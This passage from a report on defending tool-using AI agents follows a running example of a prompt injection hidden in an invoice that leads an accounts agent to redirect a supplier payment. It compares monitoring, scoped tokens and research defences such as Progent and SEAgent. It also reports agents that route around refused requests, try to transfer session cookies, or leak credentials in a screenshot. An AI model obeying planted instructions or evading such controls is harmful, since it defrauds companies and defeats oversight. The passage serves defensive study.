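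They also warn that attackers can choose file names and other text that cloud services copy into their logs, so a log entry could contain a prompt injection aimed at the investigating agent. The prototype has no defence against this. In the accounts example, the linked record includes the thief's original instruction, so an AI agent that reads it should not be able to release the held payment.

### What has been tested

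"Tested" in the table includes laboratory work and simulation. None of the tests measured how much agent misuse a working company would catch.

| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| Linked task record | Tested in part on synthetic logs. Products document fields for tool calls |
| Named owner | Documented in a product |
| Purpose that detection rules can check | Only proposed |
| Tamper-evident storage | Tested. Documented in a product for ordinary cloud logs |
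| Own-permissions rule | Only proposed |
| First-use rule | Documented in a product for resources. Only proposed for account numbers |
| Sensitive-change rule | Only proposed, though a related check on the order of steps was tested |
| No-request rule | Only proposed |
| Volume rule | Tested in simulation by hour and table. Only proposed by task |
| Decoys | Tested on small language models |
| Baselines | Documented in a product for each agent. Only proposed for each task type |
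| Combined signals | Tested in simulation on people and conventional programs |
| Holding a payment and calling the owner | Only proposed as a response to these rules |
| Automatic revocation | Tested in a laboratory. Documented in a product, but with offline detection |

### Costs, privacy and gaps in the record

Running every action through a gateway slows the agent down and adds a point of failure. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, if the gateway fails, every agent behind it stops. They consider simpler checks inside the agent enough when its actions are few and fixed and no outsider will need proof of what it did. The accounts agent has few actions, but it reads text from outsiders and can send them money, so a gateway is probably worth the delay and the added risk of failure.

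Privacy is harder to protect because storing everything an agent reads creates a second copy of the company's sensitive material. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose private records to developers and auditors who don't need them, and recommends limiting who can read the logs and how long they are kept. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The protection fails if the auditor obtains the key for a whole batch.

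A company can also remove some of the data. After repairs to its rules, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system redacted all 14 types of planted credential without redacting any of nine harmless lookalikes. Oswal and Cadeddu go further for unclassified actions, storing only the parameters' names and not their values. Omitting the values of bank details would disable the first-use rule, which relies on the account number. Storing a keyed hash of the number would be a reasonable compromise, since a monitor could check whether the number was new without keeping it in readable form.

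There is less agreement about recording an agent's reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave these traces out because they vary between models, raise privacy concerns and may be off limits under a model provider's contract. As noted earlier, a manipulated agent's explanation can be sincere and still wrong, so none of the six rules depends on one. An explanation that mentions new bank details in an invoice could still lead an analyst to the right document, so explanations are worth keeping where the contract allows.

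The linked record can also break when the agent uses an outside service. If it pays through the bank's website, the bank's log won't contain the task identifier. The gateway can record the outgoing request and the reply, but not what happens inside the bank. The Singapore Consensus gives the operator of the software that coordinates the agents the job of keeping records coherent across organisations. That operator can ask a bank or supplier to preserve the identifier but may be unable to make them do so. The thief's bank has a record of who owns account ...8826, but Dana's company can't search that bank's records.

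## Narrower permissions that turn misuse into a refused request

A monitor that watches permitted actions has to work out which are wrong. Dana's company could instead remove a permission the fraud needed, so the finance system refuses the request. The refusal protects the money and leaves a log entry that a simple rule can find.

The company could forbid any single task from both changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier. Or it could let only supplier-update tasks edit bank details, so that a task that pays invoices never has that permission.

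| Time | Request | Current permissions | No edit and payment in one task | No edits in invoice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:00 | Replace the bank details | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| 09:14:20 | Pay $9,400 | Allowed, to the thief | Refused | Allowed, to the real supplier's account |

Both restrictions produce a refusal, but the first leaves the thief's account number on file. If nobody acts on the refusal, the next invoice starts a new task with a clean history, and the agent pays the thief. Muruaga tried an attack split across two sessions in this way, and *Bounded Agents* allowed it because the system keeps a separate history for each session.

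### Refusals as signals

In Okta's lab demonstration, described earlier, a request was refused in this way. The agent could only read from the production server, and the server's own policy limited which administrator commands the agent could run. Testers asked it to analyse a map of a running program's memory, which is a plausible request in an investigation. They needed a few attempts to get the model to try, and Okta reports that the policy then blocked the command. Under a broader policy, the log would have recorded it as another command run by an authorised investigator.

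A policy can also refuse legitimate work, so a refusal doesn't prove an attack. Zhou and Zhang want tests of access control to count blocked requests, violations that went through and permitted plans that the system wrongly rejected. A SOC can use refusals as a signal only if wrongful rejections are rare. If a company's agents pay 1,000 invoices a day and the policy wrongly refuses one request per hundred invoices, those refusals alone will use up a budget of ten alerts a day. The company would do better to send an alert for every refused change of bank details, but to send one for minor refusals, such as a failed attempt to open a folder, only after several have occurred.

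An agent whose request is refused may look for another route. SC Media, a security trade publication, describes tests by Okta's researchers in which agents used other tools or tried to transfer session cookies (small files that keep a user logged in) to finish their tasks. If nobody notices the refusal, it may only delay the misuse.

### Tokens for a single task

The accounts agent's token already expires quickly, but its `suppliers:edit` scope covers every supplier and any new account number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that ordinary OAuth scopes don't encode a task's purpose, its permitted recipients or a limit on the number of calls, and don't expire when the task ends.

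Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe the gap as one between an operator, such as "transfer", and an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A newer OAuth extension lets a token carry exact values, but someone has to know those values when the token is issued. If a user asks an agent to use an account at one bank to pay a quarter of a balance at another, nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up that balance.

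In the PAuth system, each service receives the user's task and uses a language model to translate it into the calls it should expect. Fixed code then compares the agent's actual calls with those expectations. Each service signs the values it returns so the agent can't alter them on the way to the next service. If the first bank reports a balance of $400, the second will accept a payment of $100 and query one of $101.

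Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for instance by changing a recipient. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. All 100 tasks ran without a question when they spelled out every detail. In their original wording, only 71 did, because the others left out a value or told the agent to find its instructions in a file or on a web page.

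Dana's request, "Pay the invoices that came in this morning", would probably not count as fully specified, since the amounts are in the invoices. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent can read such material first and then submit a fully specified task. But in the fraud, the agent would have read the doctored invoice before writing the task. PAuth assumes that the user reviews each task carefully before submitting it, so its protection would depend on Dana noticing the new account number.

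A token for one task can also fail if several agents share the task. In Zhou and Zhang's example, two purchasing agents are each permitted to buy one item, and together they buy two when the user wanted one. Two agents could similarly each pay the same invoice, unless the payment system reserved it for one of them before either paid.

### Checks on each call and its parameters

A company can get some of the same precision by checking calls at a gateway. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do this with a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, and can set conditions on the call's parameters. For the accounts agent, the rules might be:

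```
forbid  edit_bank_details
allow   read_attachment
allow   pay_supplier   when supplier = 4471
                       and  account  = "...3310"
                       and  amount  <= 10000
```

When the agent makes a call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with any that forbid its use. The first rule whose conditions fit the call decides the outcome. If none fits, Progent blocks the call. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can continue its other work. In the fraud, the first rule would block the edit, and a direct payment to account ...8826 would be blocked because it matches no rule.

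Nobody could write such a list by hand for every invoice, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Progent compares the calls that the old policy *P* and the new policy *P′* would allow, written *A*(*P*) and *A*(*P′*). A change takes effect automatically only if it adds nothing:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Once the agent has looked up the supplier's account, for example, the model can limit payments to that account without asking anyone. If the doctored invoice leads the model to allow payments to ...8826 as well, the new policy permits calls that the old one did not, and somebody has to approve it. A solver (a program that checks logical conditions) compares the two policies, so hidden text can't influence how they are compared.

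Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On Agent Security Bench, a second test set, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

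The researchers report that agents completed about as many tasks as before, but a later comparison suggests that Progent can reduce task completion somewhat. Muruaga tested an earlier version with handwritten policies and a different model. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, compared with 68.8% and 96.2% for an undefended agent in Muruaga's tests.

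### Checks on the history of calls

In Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, the system refuses an action that would complete a prohibited combination, as described earlier. It also refuses an action that falls outside either the declared task or the permissions passed down to the agent. If the system cannot log an action, for example because the log store is unreachable, it refuses that action too, so no permitted action goes unrecorded.

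Muruaga tested this on 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one so that the results didn't depend on whether the attack tricked a model. The banking results are closest to the accounts example.

| Attack on a banking agent | Success without a defence | Success with *Bounded Agents* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sending money | 75.0% | 0% |
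| Changing the password | 87.5% | 0% |
| Changing a scheduled payment | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The attacks in the last row succeeded because the user's own task called for the same type of action. *Bounded Agents* checks the type of each action but not the values in it, so it can't distinguish a legitimate change to a scheduled payment from a malicious one. The same problem appeared on a larger scale in InjecAgent, another test set. All 544 attempts to steal data failed, but 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one permitted action to do harm succeeded.

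The defence also interfered with ordinary work. Across 949 pairs, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them. The defence also needs a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one prohibited pair, the success rate for data theft on InjecAgent rose from zero to 39.9%. All these tests were synthetic, and Muruaga designed the most demanding attacks, so the defence may perform worse against an outside attacker.

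A company can start by having the check on the declared task log violations without blocking them. Before enforcing the policy, the company would then see how many legitimate actions the policy would have refused.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) looks at where information has travelled, not at which pairs of actions have occurred. Its system, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it does and how far its results can be trusted. It then draws a graph of the information flows between tools and agents. One of its rules, slightly simplified, is:

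```
deny   tool A -> anything -> tool B
when   A returns unfiltered data from outside
and    B changes something or runs a command
and    B is of moderate or high sensitivity
```

This rule would stop the fraud, since the agent read an outsider's PDF and then edited a supplier's record. It would also stop the agent from doing its job, which is to pay invoices that arrive by email. The company would have to exempt payments from the rule but keep it for changes to bank details.

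SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero, and on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 51.4% to zero. False alarms were measured on a different test set, API-Bank, where only two legitimate tasks triggered the rules. That result is weak evidence of how often the rules would raise false alarms in a job that consists of reading outsiders' documents and acting on them.

### Limits on where data may flow

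Other systems track individual values. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, which plans an agent's steps separately from the untrusted material the agent reads, records where each value came from, and checks that record when the agent calls a tool. A related system, Fides, also labels data by confidentiality. With source labels, the finance system could accept an account number from Dana and refuse the same number from a PDF.

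A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that go into it. The SEAgent paper describes an attack on CaMeL in which a homeowner asks an agent to let her daughter in, using an ID from a recent message. A guest has added a different ID to the message. CaMeL carries out the planned steps in order but lets the wrong person in. The equivalent for Dana would be a request to update a supplier's account from an attached letter that a thief had forged.

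The company could require someone to vouch for any value from an outside source before the agent may use it in a sensitive field. Researchers call this endorsement. In the accounts example, Dana's phone call to the supplier would count as endorsement.

### Approval and approval fatigue

Endorsement, PAuth's questions and Progent's requests for wider permissions all depend on a person paying attention. *Bounded Agents* at least limits each approval to what the person saw. It scores each action by how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is. For actions above a set score, the agent needs a single-use token that is valid only for that action with those exact parameters. If Dana approved a payment to ...3310, the agent couldn't use her approval to pay ...8826.

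This doesn't help if she approves the wrong payment. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't realistically check a stream of technical calls and so turn on automatic approval. They base this on a count of calls rather than a study of users. Of their 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. NIST also warns, as mentioned earlier, that people start to approve by reflex, but neither NIST nor Sharma and colleagues measured how quickly that happens.

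The 1.0% attack rate that Shi and colleagues measured on AgentDojo already reflects careless approval, because their simulated user approved every request. The rate was zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and each proposed expansion, and 2.5% when the initial policy stayed fixed. The initial policy therefore provided most of the protection, and approving every request did little to weaken it. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, which would also tire a reviewer less than approving every call.

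A careless approval can do more damage if the system saves it for later requests. SEAgent lets the user choose to "always allow this pattern". Suppose Dana chooses this when a genuine supplier emails its new bank details. The next edit that follows an emailed document could then go through without a confirmation request, even if a thief sent the document.

Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping related actions into one clearly limited request and reusing an approval only while its conditions still hold. The person approving the request should also be told what extra access it would grant and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

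### Where narrow permissions fall short

An agent often learns what a task requires only after starting it. Zhou and Zhang propose letting it explore with limited access first and request more once it has a plan. They also point out that the permissions it needs depend on the plan it chooses. The accounts agent can check invoices inside the company without permission to send them anywhere. It needs that permission only if it chooses to use an outside analysis service, which the task doesn't require.

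Limiting the resources an agent can reach is easier than limiting its full range of actions, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026). A company could also use a less flexible agent. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off in which workflows that developers fix in advance are less flexible than those the model generates, but give attackers fewer openings. Much of invoice payment could probably follow a fixed workflow.

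When a model writes the permissions, its mistakes become part of the policy. Progent's attack rate stayed below 5% with every policy-writing model tested, but only the best model brought it down to 1%. Sharma and colleagues expect a mistranslated task to cause unnecessary questions more often than missed attacks, because PAuth queries every unexpected call. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to choose permissions for the helper agents it assigns work to. In a case study on satellite images of a disputed boundary, the trained model gave each helper fewer tools and files than the untrained one, and the task still succeeded. A single case can't show how often such a model would withhold a tool or file that a helper needs.

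Older applications may not be able to enforce a narrow permission even if the policy is right. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system turns it into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks that credential properly and would still let the agent write to Bob. The finance company described earlier had a similar problem with its IAM system. A gateway can apply the missing limits before a request reaches the application, as long as the agent can't bypass the gateway.

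Even a narrow permission doesn't block misuse that falls within it. If Dana asks for a supplier update and the supplier's letter is a forgery, the agent needs the right to edit bank details and uses it as she asked. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot stop attacks of this kind, such as when an attacker persuades an agent to favor one product among several valid choices.

### Whether existing tools are enough

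Okta argues that "governing AI agent access isn't a new problem that requires new tools". Companies already have privileged access management, which controls powerful accounts by granting access only when needed, recording sessions and removing the access afterwards. Okta's evidence is a single demonstration of its own products, in which the system created a temporary account on the server and deleted it when the session ended, and the agent never held a readable credential. Okta wants only one change, which is for each record to name both the person and the agent, as delegation allows.

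The case for strict use of these tools doesn't depend on Okta's interest, though. SC Media reports that in the researchers' tests, an agent asked to fill in a form for a fictitious business entered its whole store of passwords and keys. Another refused to reveal a token in a chat, but then posted a screenshot that showed it. Agents can't leak credentials they were never given, although according to the article, very restricted access will stop an agent from doing its job.

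Sharma and colleagues think stricter use of existing scopes can't solve the problem, because no fixed scope can express a value that depends on the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly says that the hard part is turning a request in ordinary language, and the chain of decisions that follows, into something a system can enforce, rather than the format of the token. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating such requests into structured permissions that are machine-readable and auditable.

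The two sides rely on different kinds of agent. Okta's agent investigates a server, and a list of safe commands covers most of what it should do. An agent that pays bills can do harm by running an ordinary command with one wrong number, and a list of commands can't catch that error.

Even so, Dana's company could stop the invoice fraud with tools it probably has. It could split the work between two agents with separate accounts, one to pay invoices and one to edit supplier records, with neither permitted to do the other's job. Accountants have long divided duties between clerks in the same way. The hidden instruction would then reach an agent without permission to follow it, and the finance system would log a refusal, as long as the paying agent couldn't pass the request to the other one.

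Authorisation tied to the task would add protection where the right value changes with every job, such as the exact amount of each payment. Sharma and colleagues and Muruaga both present their systems as additions to ordinary access controls, so a company can use both. It makes sense to start by tightening the controls the company already has, because the newer systems have so far been shown to work mainly on benchmarks. Neither approach would detect the forged letter unless somebody checked the account number with the supplier.
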